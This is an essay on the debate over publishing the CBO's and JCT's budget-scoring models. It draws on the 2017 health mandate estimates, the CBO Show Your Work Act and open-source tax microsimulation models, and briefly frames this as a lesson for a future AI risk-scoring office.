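# Open and closed models at budget scorekeepers, and what an AI risk scorer could publish

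## What a budget score is and what publishing its model would mean

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency of about 270 people that supplies the US Congress with budget and economic estimates. Congress created it in 1974 to have a source of figures other than the executive branch, whose estimates come mainly from the Office of Management and Budget. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) states that the agency makes no policy recommendations, but that the law requires it to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee of the House or Senate approves, and to describe the basis for each estimate. CBO (2026) counted 779 published cost estimates for 2025 and thousands of requests for informal help with drafts.

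People in Washington call a bill's cost estimate a score and the body that produces it a scorekeeper, though CBO reserves that title for the Budget Committees, which enforce the rules. A score is the difference between two projections of government spending and revenue, one if the bill became law and one if it did not. The second projection is the baseline, which CBO publishes for the coming ten years, assuming that current law generally stays in place.

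Congress has ordered CBO to depart from current law in its baseline by assuming that many large programs will continue past their expiry dates and that Social Security will pay full benefits even after its trust fund runs dry. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) attributes $3.1 trillion of the deficit the agency had projected for 2026 to 2035, before interest, to such assumptions. They also affect scores. Hadley (2018), then CBO's deputy director, explained in *The Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* that renewing one of these programs can score as zero because its cost is already in the baseline. Renewing an expiring income tax cut, however, scores as a cost because the baseline assumes the cut will end on schedule. An outsider who used CBO's model with a different baseline would therefore get a different score.

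CBO also does not produce every part of a score. For changes to income, estate and gift, excise and payroll taxes, it must use estimates from the staff of the congressional Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT). CBO usually estimates other revenue itself, including customs duties, Federal Reserve remittances, and fees and fines. JCT's staff start from CBO's revenue baseline and, according to JCT's *Overview of Revenue Estimating Responsibilities*, build their estimates mainly on large samples of confidential tax returns. So if only CBO published its models, the score of a tax bill would be about as opaque as before.

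A score can decide a bill's fate because Congress's budget rules depend on specific dollar amounts. Budget resolutions give each committee an allocation, and a member can raise a point of order (a formal objection that a bill breaks a rule) against a bill that exceeds it. CBO therefore has to publish a single figure, from the middle of the range it thinks likely, even when that range is wide. The figure is advisory, and the Budget Committees can use another, but Congress generally relies on CBO and JCT when it judges whether a bill complies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (2022). Much of a score's effect comes earlier and out of public view, when sponsors redraft a bill after seeing a preliminary estimate. The political effect can also be large. Marron (2009) recalled in *Understanding CBO Health Cost Estimates* that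 budget considerations helped derail President Clinton's health reform in the 1990s.

### From legal text to a ten-year number

Suppose a bill entitles veterans to $1,500 a year for hearing care if they have hearing loss and worked for at least a year on an aircraft carrier's flight deck. The Department of Veterans Affairs decides what counts as proof. A second section taxes headphones, through an excise tax, to cover part of the cost. The bill and its figures are invented, but the scoring steps follow ones that CBO and JCT take.

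| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People who served on flight decks | 400,000 | Data: military service records |
| Alive in an average year of the period | 300,000 | Model: survival by age |
| Of those, with hearing loss | 120,000 | Research: medical studies |
| Of those, without an equivalent payment already | 100,000 | Data: veterans' benefit records |
| Of those, who would claim | 60,000 | Judgement: take-up in similar programs |
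| Net cost in a full year | $80 million | $90 million in payments, less $10 million of care already in the baseline |
| Net spending over ten years | $680 million | Judgement: nothing in year one, half in year two, eight full years |
| Net revenue over ten years | $405 million | JCT's estimate |
| Score: increase in the deficit | $275 million | Subtraction |

Before any of this arithmetic, someone has to read the bill and decide what it would change, and that reading alone can determine the estimate. In a primer on uncertainty, CBO (2025) described a 2019 bill to clarify that the Indian Health Service must treat Native Americans held in tribal and federal detention centers, regardless of where they came from. The Service thought the text could require it to provide significantly more care. CBO's analysts thought it only cleared up an occasional confusion, and they estimated no significant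 cost. The phrase about proof in the hearing bill is also open to interpretation. If the department accepted a veteran's own word as proof, more veterans would be eligible.

The narrowing from 400,000 people to 100,000 resembles CBO's estimate for a 2019 law on veterans who had served in the seas near Vietnam. CBO started with a Defense Department count, then estimated how many had a qualifying illness, how many were still alive and how many already received a payment. It relied mostly on data and research, and used a model to fill a gap between them.

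The take-up rate has less evidence behind it, because nobody has data on claims for a benefit that does not exist. For a 2020 bill that would have given service members longer to decide whether to pay into an education benefit, CBO estimated that 75 percent would take part, and it acknowledged that it based the figure on limited information. Assuming 75 percent take-up for the hearing bill instead of 60 would raise the score from $275 million to $445 million. If the department needed two years to begin payments instead of one, the score would fall to $195 million. Neither assumption comes from the survival model, the only thing in the table that most people would call a model.

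For the tax, JCT's staff would estimate how many headphones people would buy at the higher price. If those sales yielded $60 million a year for nine years, the staff would then subtract an offset, a quarter of that revenue in this example, because an excise tax reduces the incomes that other federal taxes are levied on. Both offices count changes in behavior, such as people buying fewer headphones, but in a conventional estimate they hold the size of the whole economy fixed. Congress asks for the wider "dynamic" effects only in certain cases, usually for very large bills.

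Some real scores require less modeling than this. For a program to reimburse towns after spills of hazardous cargo, CBO's analysts expected about 80 incidents a year at an average of $230,000 each, or roughly $18 million a year. Others require far more. In *Testimony on Seven Things to Know About CBO's Analyses* (2018), Hall, then CBO's director, described health insurance estimates that combined a simulation of insurance coverage, models of Medicaid and JCT's individual tax model. Even for those estimates, he said, people chose the models, turned the legal changes into inputs and combined the results with other evidence.

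### Five degrees of openness

A demand that CBO publish its model could mean at least five things. They run roughly from least to most revealing, although an agency can release a tool without its code, or code without an explanation.

The least a scorekeeper can publish about its model is a written basis of estimate, the passage in a score where CBO explains how it reached the number. Most CBO cost estimates have one. For the hearing bill, it might run to a page and give the 100,000 eligible veterans, the 60 percent take-up and the year's delay. A reader could check the multiplication, and a veterans' group could object that its members claim benefits at a much higher rate. But neither could tell how the analysts estimated that 300,000 of the 400,000 people who served are still alive.

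Model documentation, a written account of a model's method without the means to run it, would help with that. An actuary could see which death rates CBO used and whether the analysts had adjusted them for veterans, and she could build her own version. If her version gave 280,000 survivors, though, she would not know whether the difference from CBO's figure came from different data, an unstated choice or a programming mistake. Documentation can also explain how analysts turn a law's provisions into model inputs. *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026) does this for the 2025 reconciliation act, a large tax and spending law.

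An interactive tool lets outsiders change some of the assumptions and see a new result. CBO already offers a few, including a calculator for the cost of servicing federal debt and a workbook for alternative economic scenarios. With a tool for the hearing bill, a senator's aide could find that the headphone tax would cover the whole cost if the payment were lowered to about $960 a year. That answer holds only if a smaller payment attracts as many claimants as a larger one. If CBO's programmers had not linked the number of claimants to the size of the payment, the aide would get a precise but misleading figure without any warning.

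Released code removes that blind spot, because a competent reader can see which quantities depend on which. She might find that the program counted each veteran's final year twice, or that 0.60 was simply typed in as the take-up rate. She could also run the program on made-up records to see how it behaves. Without the service records, she still could not confirm the 300,000. Some of CBO's releases are mainly code. Its *Transparency at CBO* (2026), for example, lists code for building a person-level summary file from Medicaid data. An outsider can read and criticize that code without having the data.

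A full replication package adds the data and instructions, including the order in which to run the files. With it, an outsider should be able to reproduce the $680 million in spending exactly, and could then substitute better data. She would need a second package from JCT to reproduce the $275 million score. CBO has posted a repository for replicating its evaluation of how accurate its past budget projections were. That evaluation is easier to replicate than most scores because it compares published projections with published outcomes. For the hearing bill, the service and benefit records describe identifiable people, and the confidentiality of tax returns would restrict what JCT could include in its package.

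### What people want when they ask for transparency

People who ask a scorekeeper to publish its model may want any of three things. Some want to understand a number, such as why the hearing bill costs $275 million. Others want to vary the assumptions, perhaps because they think 60 percent take-up is wrong. Still others want to reproduce the number, to check that it follows from the stated data and method.

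The three wishes call for different releases. A good basis of estimate would serve the first person better than any amount of code. A simple tool, or even a table showing the score at several take-up rates, would satisfy the second. Only the third needs the full package. If she runs both CBO's files and JCT's and gets $275 million, she has ruled out an undisclosed step. She can also search the code for errors in the calculation, which the first two people have no way to find. But she still doesn't know whether 60 percent of eligible veterans would claim, which is where the score is most likely to be wrong.

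CBO's stated goals for transparency are to help people understand its work thoroughly, to help them gauge how estimates would change if policies or circumstances differed, and to make its analyses more credible by showing the data, research and expert advice behind them. The first two correspond to the wishes to understand an estimate and to vary its assumptions. Replication is one of several ways to achieve the third. CBO posts segments of code so that researchers can replicate some results, but it has not made that a condition of issuing a score.

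People take one of three positions, depending largely on how they rank these wishes. Supporters of the CBO Show Your Work Act, a proposal to make the agency publish its models and data, put reproduction first and want outsiders to be able to replicate every score. *A Good Start*, from the newsletter libertylensecon, extends the demand for code and data to JCT. Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, put understanding first in *Oversight of the Congressional Budget Office* (2018). He called scoring a judgement exercise and urged Congress to ask for a fuller basis of estimate instead of software and data. CBO takes a position between these two. It publishes models, code and data "when practicable", and weighs that work against its duty to answer Congress on time.

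The disagreement is over four questions, most of them open to evidence. Can analysts prepare replicable estimates at the speed a legislature demands? Would outsiders find errors in a public model and get them corrected? Would drafters use the model to shape bills that score well but work badly? How much of a score can anyone reproduce when the data behind it are confidential? An independent office that estimated catastrophic risk from AI would face the same questions, because its figures could also determine what others are allowed to do, some of its inputs would be dangerous to publish, and others would belong to the developers it was checking.

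## The case that outsiders should be able to replicate every score

Critics of closed models want scores to be replicable because so much depends on them. *Broken Budgeting* (Sarin 2026) observes that anyone who spends time around policy debates in Washington will notice how central revenue estimates are to policymakers' decisions. The critics argue that if a score can stop a bill from passing, the people voting on the bill should be able to check how the scorekeeper got it. They don't consider a written explanation enough, because nobody can run it to reproduce the score.

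### The black-box charge

By 2014 conservative writers were calling the scorekeepers a black box. Yuval Levin, a policy scholar, made the argument in National Review's *Modernizing the CBO* (2014). He praised CBO's economists but complained that closed models made their scores look arbitrary, and that most members of Congress had to wait many months for a score without knowing whether an idea was worth the work. Outside groups had responded by building models of the official models, so people who could pay for them could already anticipate CBO's scores. According to Levin, the Obama administration paid the MIT economist Jonathan Gruber $400,000, mostly for the use of a model close enough to CBO's to predict its scores.

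Levin wanted CBO and JCT to maintain a public model and a set of official assumptions. Anyone could then calculate a proposal's official score immediately, change the assumptions to see how the score changed, and send the agencies improvements. Current and former CBO officials had told him that the agency had no single model to open, only complex spreadsheets and a careful procedure for applying them, which he took as a reason to build one.

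Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry made the same demand in The Week's *Open source the CBO!*. He could think of only one objection with any merit, that scores would lose their authority once each party could produce its own. He replied that people already question the dubious figures think tanks publish, whereas CBO's figures are hard to question. Levin's design answers the objection better, because Congress would still have one official score, calculated on the official assumptions, and anyone with a rival number would have to say which assumption they had changed.

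### The health insurance estimates of 2017

The argument reached Congress during the 2017 debate over health insurance. That March, CBO and JCT estimated that the American Health Care Act, the House Republicans' bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act (ACA), would cut deficits by $337 billion over a decade and leave 14 million more people uninsured in 2018 and 24 million more in 2026. CBO attributed most of the 2018 increase to ending the penalties under the individual mandate, the ACA's requirement that most people have insurance. For the version that the House passed, CBO put the savings at $119 billion and the increase in the uninsured at 23 million. That estimate came out after the vote, and Jensen (2017), in *The CBO's Forecasts Are Bogus*, blamed the delay on CBO's refusal to share its models. Jensen ran a center for open-source policy models at the American Enterprise Institute,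 a think tank.

The dispute was over how strongly the mandate made people get insurance. In *Make CBO Show Their Work*, Senator Mike Lee of Utah singled out the least intuitive consequence of CBO's assumption. He wrote that CBO's models implied more than 7 million people would drop Medicaid if Congress repealed the mandate, even though Medicaid was free to them and the repeal would not cut it (Lee, 2017). Repeal could still reduce enrollment. Someone who looks for insurance only because the law requires it may discover that she qualifies for Medicaid, and without the mandate she might never look. But it is hard to know how many such people there are.

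In November 2017, CBO and JCT estimated in *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate* that repealing the mandate alone would save $338 billion over ten years and leave 13 million more people uninsured in 2027. CBO's table attributed $179 billion in savings to Medicaid and $185 billion to subsidies for individual policies. CBO explained that "nonfinancial effects", such as people's tendency to comply with laws, amplified the effect of the penalty. The report's summary gave no figure for this amplification.

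Outsiders could not look up the figure in a model either. The Heritage Foundation's *How the CBO Can Begin to Earn Back the Public's Confidence* (2017) noted that health models usually represent a mandate through take-up probabilities, the chance that a person in given circumstances gets insurance. Heritage found a 50-page overview of CBO's health model, dated 2007, but could not tell from it how CBO had since changed its treatment of mandates.

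Lee also argued that CBO's earlier projections had failed. In 2010 CBO expected 21 million people to have insurance in 2016 through the ACA's exchanges, its marketplaces for individual policies. Lee put the actual number at 10 million, while the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, put it at 12.7 million. The American Action Forum's *Comparing ACA Projections to Actual Performance* (2021) found that from 2016 on, enrollment was more than 11 million below the first estimates each year. Lee said CBO had missed Medicaid enrollment too, by around 100 percent, because it had forecast growth of 17 million but 34 million people had signed up. That comparison is weaker because it counts everyone who joined after the law passed, whatever the reason, and nobody can separate the previously eligible people who joined because of the law from those who would have joined anyway.

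CBO made that last point in a review of its own ACA projections, which gives a more mixed picture than Lee's. For 2016, CBO's original estimate of the main coverage subsidies was 43 percent too high, and its 2013 update was still 29 percent too high. For 2014 and 2015 together, the original was 14 percent too high and the update 14 percent too low. CBO's projections of total coverage were closer. In 2010 it projected that 92 percent of people under 65 would have insurance in 2016, and in 2013 it projected 89 percent. The actual share was 90 percent. According to a fact check on the website of the broadcaster WBIR, the total was close because CBO overestimated coverage through the exchanges but underestimated it through the expansion of Medicaid. The 2010 projection also assumed that every state would expand Medicaid. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank, pointed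 out that the Supreme Court later made the expansion optional and 19 states had not adopted it.

An accurate total doesn't show that the mandate assumption was right, though, because errors in one part can offset errors in another. CBO moved toward its critics on the mandate in May 2018, when it cut the projected coverage loss for 2027 from 13 million people to 8.5 million (HealthExec, *Individual mandate repeal won't be as bad for insurance coverage*). Actuaries at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services expected an even smaller loss of 4 million over the decade (Washington Examiner, *CMS actuaries break with CBO*). *The Effect of Eliminating the Individual Mandate Penalty* (Eibner 2018) showed why estimates differed so much. Under different assumptions about behavior, the coverage loss ranged from 2.8 million people to 13 million, and the budget effect ranged from an $8 billion reduction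 in the deficit to a $3.6 billion increase.

With a public model, members of Congress could have seen before they voted how heavily the result depended on one of those assumptions, though not which assumption was right. CBO did improve its method without publishing code, by consulting experts at the American Enterprise Institute, the RAND Corporation, the Urban Institute and elsewhere, but the improvement came too late for the decision. In November 2017, CBO acknowledged that its preliminary results showed smaller effects on both coverage and the budget, but it published the old-method figures because Congress was already considering changes to the mandate. Republicans who thought the coverage losses were exaggerated had reason to think the $338 billion in savings was exaggerated too. Congress eliminated the penalty in that year's tax law.

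### The tax estimates of 2025

The same charge came back in 2025 over taxes. On June 4 CBO estimated that the "One Big Beautiful Bill", the Republicans' tax and spending bill, would add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, and many Republicans dismissed the figure because they distrusted its source. *Checking the Scorekeepers* (2025), the first essay in the libertylensecon series, argued that this distrust should worry people who want smaller deficits. If lawmakers can dismiss a score because its model is hidden, they can do so even when the score is a sound warning.

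The essay also argues that past errors have tended to favor Democratic bills. Its main example is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. CBO and JCT estimated that the law's energy subsidies would cost about $370 billion, while Goldman Sachs later put the figure closer to $1.2 trillion. The essay concedes that scoring conventions and later agency decisions explain part of the gap. But CBO's error on the ACA subsidies for 2016 made a Democratic law look more expensive than it was. The claim that scores are closed has much better support than the claim that they are biased.

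The case for letting outsiders replicate every score is best supported at the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT). *(Un)Conventional Tax Scoring* (2025) tries to trace how JCT's staff account for people changing their behavior when taxes change. JCT's individual tax model, written in Fortran, handles mechanical choices, such as whether a taxpayer would owe less by itemizing deductions. The staff usually estimate other responses separately, including how many eligible people would claim a credit, and add a dollar adjustment to the model's result. Publishing the model's code would therefore show only part of how a score is calculated.

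The hidden values include JCT's elasticities of taxable income, which, according to the essay, it does not disclose even on request. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if people keep 1 percent less of each extra dollar they earn, the income they report falls by 0.5 percent. JCT cites research with values from 0.1 to 1.0, and uses a narrower elasticity that leaves out changes in how much people work.

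The choice of elasticity can greatly change the revenue estimate. Suppose Congress raises the top income tax rate from 37 to 39.6 percent, and a taxpayer has $1 million of income taxed at the top rate. If nobody reacts, the increase brings in $26,000. But the taxpayer now keeps 60.4 cents of each extra dollar instead of 63, a fall of about 4 percent. The extra revenue is about $24,400 with an elasticity of 0.1 and about $9,700 with an elasticity of 1.0. An outsider who knew everything about JCT's method except the elasticity could still be wrong by more than half.

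For very large bills, JCT also estimates effects on the wider economy, using three economic models. It publishes the models' important parameters, but the essay found no public method for weighting the three results, and JCT describes the weights as tailored to each bill. Outsiders cannot reproduce such an estimate before JCT releases it, and they cannot tell whether the staff weight the models consistently across bills.

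### What the CBO Show Your Work Act would require

Lee proposed the CBO Show Your Work Act as a remedy in 2017, and Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio has carried it in the House. Davidson introduced the current version, the *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025), as H.R. 724. It would amend section 402 of the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, which covers CBO's cost estimates. CBO's director would have to give the required material to members of Congress and post it on the agency's website.

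The bill would first require CBO to publish every fiscal model, policy model and data preparation routine that it uses to estimate the "fiscal, social, or economic effects of legislation". That would cover both the simulation behind the health coverage figures and the programs that clean raw records before a model uses them. In the hearing-care example, such a program might contain the rule for handling veterans with no recorded date of death, which would change the score without appearing in the survival model.

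CBO would also have to publish any update to these tools. If that rule had applied in 2018, outsiders could have compared the old and new treatments of the mandate to work out how much of the drop from 13 million to 8.5 million came from the new method and how much from newer data.

The most demanding clause concerns individual scores. For each estimate of a bill's fiscal effects, CBO would have to publish the "data, programs, models, assumptions, and other details of the computations" that people outside CBO would need to replicate it. The clause sets no minimum size, so CBO would have to publish this material for the hearing-care bill as well as for a multi-trillion-dollar tax law. The clause is not limited to the formal estimates that section 402 already requires, so it might also reach the preliminary estimates that CBO gives sponsors in private. If it did, CBO would have to reveal drafts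 that their sponsors had not released.

The bill does not define replication any further, so it leaves open whether an outsider must match the score to the dollar or only come close, and whether the work should require only a laptop or a team of specialists. The bill also sets no deadline for posting the package, so on a literal reading CBO could post it after the vote. CBO would not have to defend its assumptions, such as the take-up rate for hearing care.

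A separate clause sets out what CBO must publish in place of data it is not allowed to disclose. All of these duties would begin six months after the bill became law, and the bill provides no money or staff for them. They would apply only to CBO, so JCT could go on withholding its elasticities, which is why libertylensecon wants Congress to widen the Act before passing it.

Congress has shown little interest in doing either. The 2017 health dispute did bring CBO other kinds of pressure. The House held votes on cutting its funding, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *A Review of CBO's 2018 Transparency Initiatives*, and the House Budget Committee planned five oversight hearings, starting with the one where Holtz-Eakin testified. But the Act has stalled each time. Lee's 2019 version had 19 Republican cosponsors in the Senate, according to Causes' *Should the Congressional Budget Office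 Have to Show its Work*. Davidson's 2023 version had 24 cosponsors, all Republicans, and ProPublica's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2023) lists no action after its referral to committee on the day he introduced it. H.R. 724 has 36 sponsors and no recorded votes, according to Open States' *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025). As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025) listed no action after January 24, 2025, when the House sent the bill to the Budget Committee.

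### The comparison with economics journals

Supporters of the Act argue that its requirements are not unusual. Lee modeled it on the data policy of the American Economic Association, which requires authors in its journals to make their data readily available to any researcher who wants to replicate their work. He saw no serious argument for exempting the country's most influential economic modelers from a rule that binds other economists. If anything, the stakes may justify a stricter rule for CBO. Other researchers can ignore a journal article that is wrong, but a bill scored above its committee's allocation faces a point of order even if the score is wrong.

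When Lee (2019) reintroduced the bill, he used the 2009 stimulus law to show the harm of closed models. By his account, CBO predicted that unemployment would fall to 6 percent by 2012, but it fell only to 7.8 percent. He concluded that nobody could know what went wrong because CBO had never published the models. An error like this can have at least two causes. CBO may have overestimated the effect of the stimulus, or it may have underestimated how bad the economy would have been without it. Only the first is an error about the stimulus law itself. Someone with the model could rerun it with the economic conditions that actually occurred and see how much of the error remained. Replication packages make this sort of work possible in economics.

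The comparison is limited, however, because CBO has less control than a researcher over its questions and its schedule. A sensible researcher chooses a question that the available data can answer. If the data on hearing-care claims turn out to be useless, she can write about something else, but CBO has to score the bill that the committee approved. She can also take a year to tidy her code before submitting an article, and a journal can delay publication until the package works. CBO has a legislature waiting, and the bill may change while its analysts work. The American Health Care Act needed new estimates within weeks because its text had changed.

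Not all policy analysts work to the journals' standard, either. Hoces de la Guardia, of the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences, contrasts policy analysis with the social sciences that have turned toward openness and replication. A score is more like a consultant's report with a deadline than a journal article, though Lee was right that scholars replicate one another's work.

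These differences count more against some parts of the Act than others. CBO keeps its health insurance simulation for years and uses it for many bills, so its staff could prepare the code for publication between deadlines, much as a researcher would. The journal standard therefore supports the clause on standing models fairly well. It gives less support to a full package for each of the 779 cost estimates CBO published in 2025, many on subjects the analysts did not choose and might never score again.

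### What open tax models already do

Outsiders have meanwhile built public models, and Congress uses them. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises members and committees, has started running two of them for offices that want a rough revenue figure before JCT can supply one. They are Tax-Calculator, from the Policy Simulation Library (PSL), a project to which Jensen contributed, and Tax-Simulator, from the Budget Lab at Yale. Both take a sample of taxpayer records, apply current law and then a proposed law to each record, and add up the differences. The source code for both is on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

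CRS's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) tested both models against JCT's published estimates for six existing tax provisions. Five reduce revenue, and the sixth, the tax on investment income, raises it.

| Provision, effect on revenue in 2026 ($ billions) | Budget Lab | PSL | JCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rates on capital gains and dividends | 291.2 | 290.0 | 252.3 |
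| Child tax credit | 135.9 | 142.5 | 128.4 |
| Earned income tax credit | 71.6 | 73.6 | 67.2 |
| Deduction for pass-through business owners | 70.1 | 62.0 | 76.4 |
| Deduction for state and local taxes | 60.0 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| Tax on high earners' investment income | 57.3 | 75.7 | 61.4 |

The Budget Lab's figures fall within 10 percent of JCT's for every provision except capital gains, and PSL's gaps range from 7 to 23 percent. That is close enough to help an aide compare two ideas, but not to enforce a committee's allocation. The test also covers only single provisions of existing law. A score of a whole bill would be harder to match, because provisions interact and taxpayers respond to all of them at once.

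CRS also ran 11 hypothetical tax changes through both models, and here the models' openness helped more than their accuracy. The two agreed within about 1 percent on raising the top rate to 39.6 percent, at $459 billion and $465 billion over ten years. But on cutting the top capital gains rate from 20 to 18 percent, the Budget Lab's model showed a loss of $220 billion and PSL's a loss of $122 billion. That difference had to come from the models' underlying data on capital gains, because their assumptions about behavior couldn't explain it. The Budget Lab assumes that people sell more assets when the tax falls, and PSL by default assumes no change, but CRS worked out that giving either model the other's assumption would widen the gap.

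CRS traced another gap by reading the code and talking to the Budget Lab. For a proposal to apply the Social Security tax to all wages, the Budget Lab projected $2.4 trillion in revenue and PSL projected nearly $2.9 trillion. Their payroll tax figures almost matched, but the Budget Lab's model assumes that employers who pay more payroll tax will pay lower wages, which reduces income tax receipts. PSL's model lacks that assumption, while CBO and JCT use a similar one, so a congressional office that knows this can expect the official score to be lower than PSL's.

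CRS could not do the same for the gaps between either model and JCT. It could only list possible causes: JCT's more recent confidential tax data, a different baseline and different assumptions about behavior. This is the critics' best evidence, because an outsider can find out why two open models disagree but can usually only guess why an open model disagrees with JCT.

Even the open models are not fully open. Both normally run on records built using a restricted 2015 file of Internal Revenue Service tax returns, which users must get themselves because CRS is not allowed to share its copy. Tax-Calculator can also run on a public household survey, but CRS recommends this only for learning how the model's tax logic works, because the results differ. The age of the 2015 file also hurts accuracy, because the file does not directly report the business information needed for the pass-through deduction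 and each model has to estimate it. When CRS tested a larger deduction, the Budget Lab's model estimated a cost of $199 billion and PSL's estimated $67 billion.

Old assumptions about the law can cause as much trouble as old data. In *Comparison with External Estimates*, PolicyEngine, another open modeling group, compares its estimates for the taxation of Social Security benefits with outside figures. It estimates that taxing all benefits would raise $880 billion from 2026 to 2035 if nobody changed their behavior. It also warns that the outside figures predate the 2025 tax law, which gave older people a temporary $6,000 deduction. The deduction reduced the revenue from taxing benefits under current law, and so the revenue the government would lose by ending the tax. A reader who missed the warning could mistake the effect of the new law for a disagreement between models.

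The task of a tax model is also easier than that of the model that started the argument in 2017. Most of the rules a tax model applies are written in the tax code, and a programmer can copy them. The 2017 model had to estimate how many people would give up free Medicaid once the mandate was gone, which no statute specifies.

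## The case that a score is a judgement no published code can reproduce

If no statute says how many people would give up free Medicaid, someone at CBO has to decide. Holtz-Eakin, who directed the agency for nearly three years from 2003, thinks a score consists mainly of decisions like that. He told the House Budget Committee in March 2018 that models help analysts with some aspects of a policy but are largely too crude to capture what a particular bill says. CBO therefore can't simply run a model for every proposal, as many people imagine it does. How fast the Treasury pays money out, for example, depends on how hard a program is to set up and how capable the responsible agency is. CBO's staff know a lot about such things from experience, but formal models don't contain them. For that reason, he called the demand for replication "misplaced" and objected to treating CBO as "merely a glorified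 calculator".

His best example is in his spoken testimony, transcribed in the House Budget Committee's *CBO Oversight* (2018). As director he had to score a federal backstop for insurers against terrorism, which meant estimating losses from an unknown attack at an unknown place with an unknown weapon. An analyst could still write a program for this that, for example, multiplies the yearly chance of an attack by the average insured loss and by the government's share. With invented figures of 2 percent, $20 billion and one half, the program would return $200 million a year. With a 5 percent chance, it would return $500 million. The government's share would come from the bill, but the analyst would have to supply the other two numbers, and anyone who downloaded the program would learn little beyond the formula.

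Alice Rivlin, CBO's first director, made much the same point at the hearing. Congress often considers policies that nobody has tried, she said, so the staff have to reason by analogy from fragmentary data about vaguely similar programs.

Holtz-Eakin also argued that the purpose of scoring is to rank competing proposals correctly by cost, not to forecast. That requires CBO to treat all proposals alike, so it will score a bill in November against a baseline from March even if the economy has changed. This is a good answer to people who judge scores only by later outcomes, but it also gives some support to the case for openness. If consistency is the goal, outsiders have a reason to ask whether analysts made the same judgements about two rival bills, and they can't check unless CBO writes those judgements down.

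### A fuller basis of estimate

Holtz-Eakin wanted CBO to write down the assumptions behind its scores. He suggested that the committee ask for specific additions to the basis of estimate, such as the "four key behavioral assumptions" behind a score, or a warning that a bill would require a lot of new regulation. He thought members who found the explanations unsatisfying should tell CBO what was missing. Assumptions about how the executive branch would behave deserved particular attention, because they don't come from a model.

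He had a precedent from his time as director. After Congress created Medicare's prescription drug program, CBO published about 50 pages explaining how it had estimated the cost, and members could then dispute it. But CBO wrote this only after the debate, because its analysts had no time to write it while Congress was considering the bill. A full written explanation can therefore come too late for the vote, just as a replication package can.

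### How CBO scored section 71301

Section 71301 of the 2025 reconciliation act shows how much judgement a large score can contain. It restricts which immigrants can claim the premium tax credit, a subsidy for insurance bought on the ACA's marketplaces. From 2027 it excludes, among others, refugees, people granted asylum or waiting for a decision, people with temporary protected status, and temporary workers. According to CBO (2026), the credit remains open to citizens, lawful permanent residents, Cuban and Haitian entrants, and people covered by compacts with certain Pacific island states.

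CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) lists the act's effects in dollars by fiscal year. Representative Andrew Clyde noted that the score showed savings of $69.765 billion over ten years from one provision, and asked how many immigrants, by class, the provision would affect. In its reply, CBO described how it made the estimate. The labels in the last column below are an interpretation, not CBO's.

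| Step | What CBO did | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identified the immigration statuses that lose eligibility | Judgement, though a narrow one here |
| 2 | Counted people with those statuses, from Citizenship and Immigration Services and State Department records | Data |
| 3 | Adjusted the counts to match its January 2025 population projections | Computation, using projections that contain judgements |
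| 4 | Adjusted them again for court rulings and administrative actions up to April 10, 2025 | Judgement |
| 5 | Kept only people who met the credit's other conditions, such as the income limits | Data and computation |
| 6 | Estimated how many of those would enroll, assuming that recent immigrants use federal benefits less than similar people born in the US | Judgement, informed by research |
| 7 | Converted lost enrollment into dollars | Not described |

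Released code would be most useful for steps 3 and 5, where a programmer could make a mistake that readers of the prose wouldn't notice. At step 6 the code would probably show a rate, or a formula for one, but not where it came from. CBO cites research for its assumption, including an Urban Institute study that found one in seven adults in immigrant families avoided public benefit programs in 2018. CBO still has to use judgement to estimate from that research the share of asylum applicants who would claim a tax credit in 2034.

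Even someone who had all the code could get step 4 wrong. CBO used the April date for all the reconciliation legislation so that its estimates would be consistent. Its estimates for the act also reflect a marketplace rule as the administration proposed it in March 2025, although a final version came out in June (CBO 2025). An outsider who sensibly updated the model to the rules in force when the act passed would get a different answer from CBO's.

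### What simple division can recover

CBO told Clyde that the provision would reduce marketplace enrollment by an average of 800,000 people a year from 2025 to 2034. It measured this in person-years, so two people who each lose six months of subsidized coverage count as one. The ten-year total is 8 million person-years, and the savings average about $8,700 per person-year. CBO also expected a yearly reduction of 200,000 in the Basic Health Program, through which states can insure people with incomes somewhat above the usual Medicaid limit. Including this reduction raises the total to 10 million person-years and lowers the average saving to about $7,000.

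The lower figure is the better guess if the $69.8 billion includes what the federal government would have paid states for the Basic Health Program, but CBO's answer doesn't make clear whether it does. If 800,000 was rounded from a figure between 750,000 and 850,000, the first result could be anywhere from $8,200 to $9,300. The savings also leave out part of the provision's effect on the budget. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Medicaid, CHIP and Affordable Care Act Marketplace Cuts and Other Health Provisions* (2025), CBO's figures for single provisions are gross changes in spending and exclude changes in revenue. Part of a tax credit can reduce the tax someone owes, and the budget records that part as lower revenue.

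The average also hides an increase over time. CBO estimated savings of $21.775 billion over the first five years, with marketplace enrollment lower by 600,000 a year, or about $7,300 per person-year. That leaves $48 billion and 5 million person-years for the second five years, or about $9,600 per person-year. Rising premiums probably explain some of the increase. A change in who loses coverage could also contribute, as could a mismatch in dates, because the savings are for fiscal years and the enrollment figures may be for calendar years. Dividing savings by enrollment can't show how much each of these contributed.

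It also cannot recover the enrollment rate, the assumption a critic would most want to test. If 2 million people a year were eligible and 40 percent enrolled, there would be 800,000 enrollees. The total would be the same if 1.6 million were eligible and 50 percent enrolled. Both pairs of numbers are invented, and either would fit what CBO published. But at $8,700 per person-year, raising the enrollment rate by ten percentage points would add about $17 billion to the ten-year savings in the first case and $14 billion in the second.

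Lawmakers who wanted to exempt refugees would have a similar problem. CBO estimated the total effect without breaking it down by immigration status, partly because some people have more than one. For example, someone let into the country on parole may also have a pending asylum claim. Code that calculated the total could not estimate the cost of exempting refugees unless it tracked them separately.

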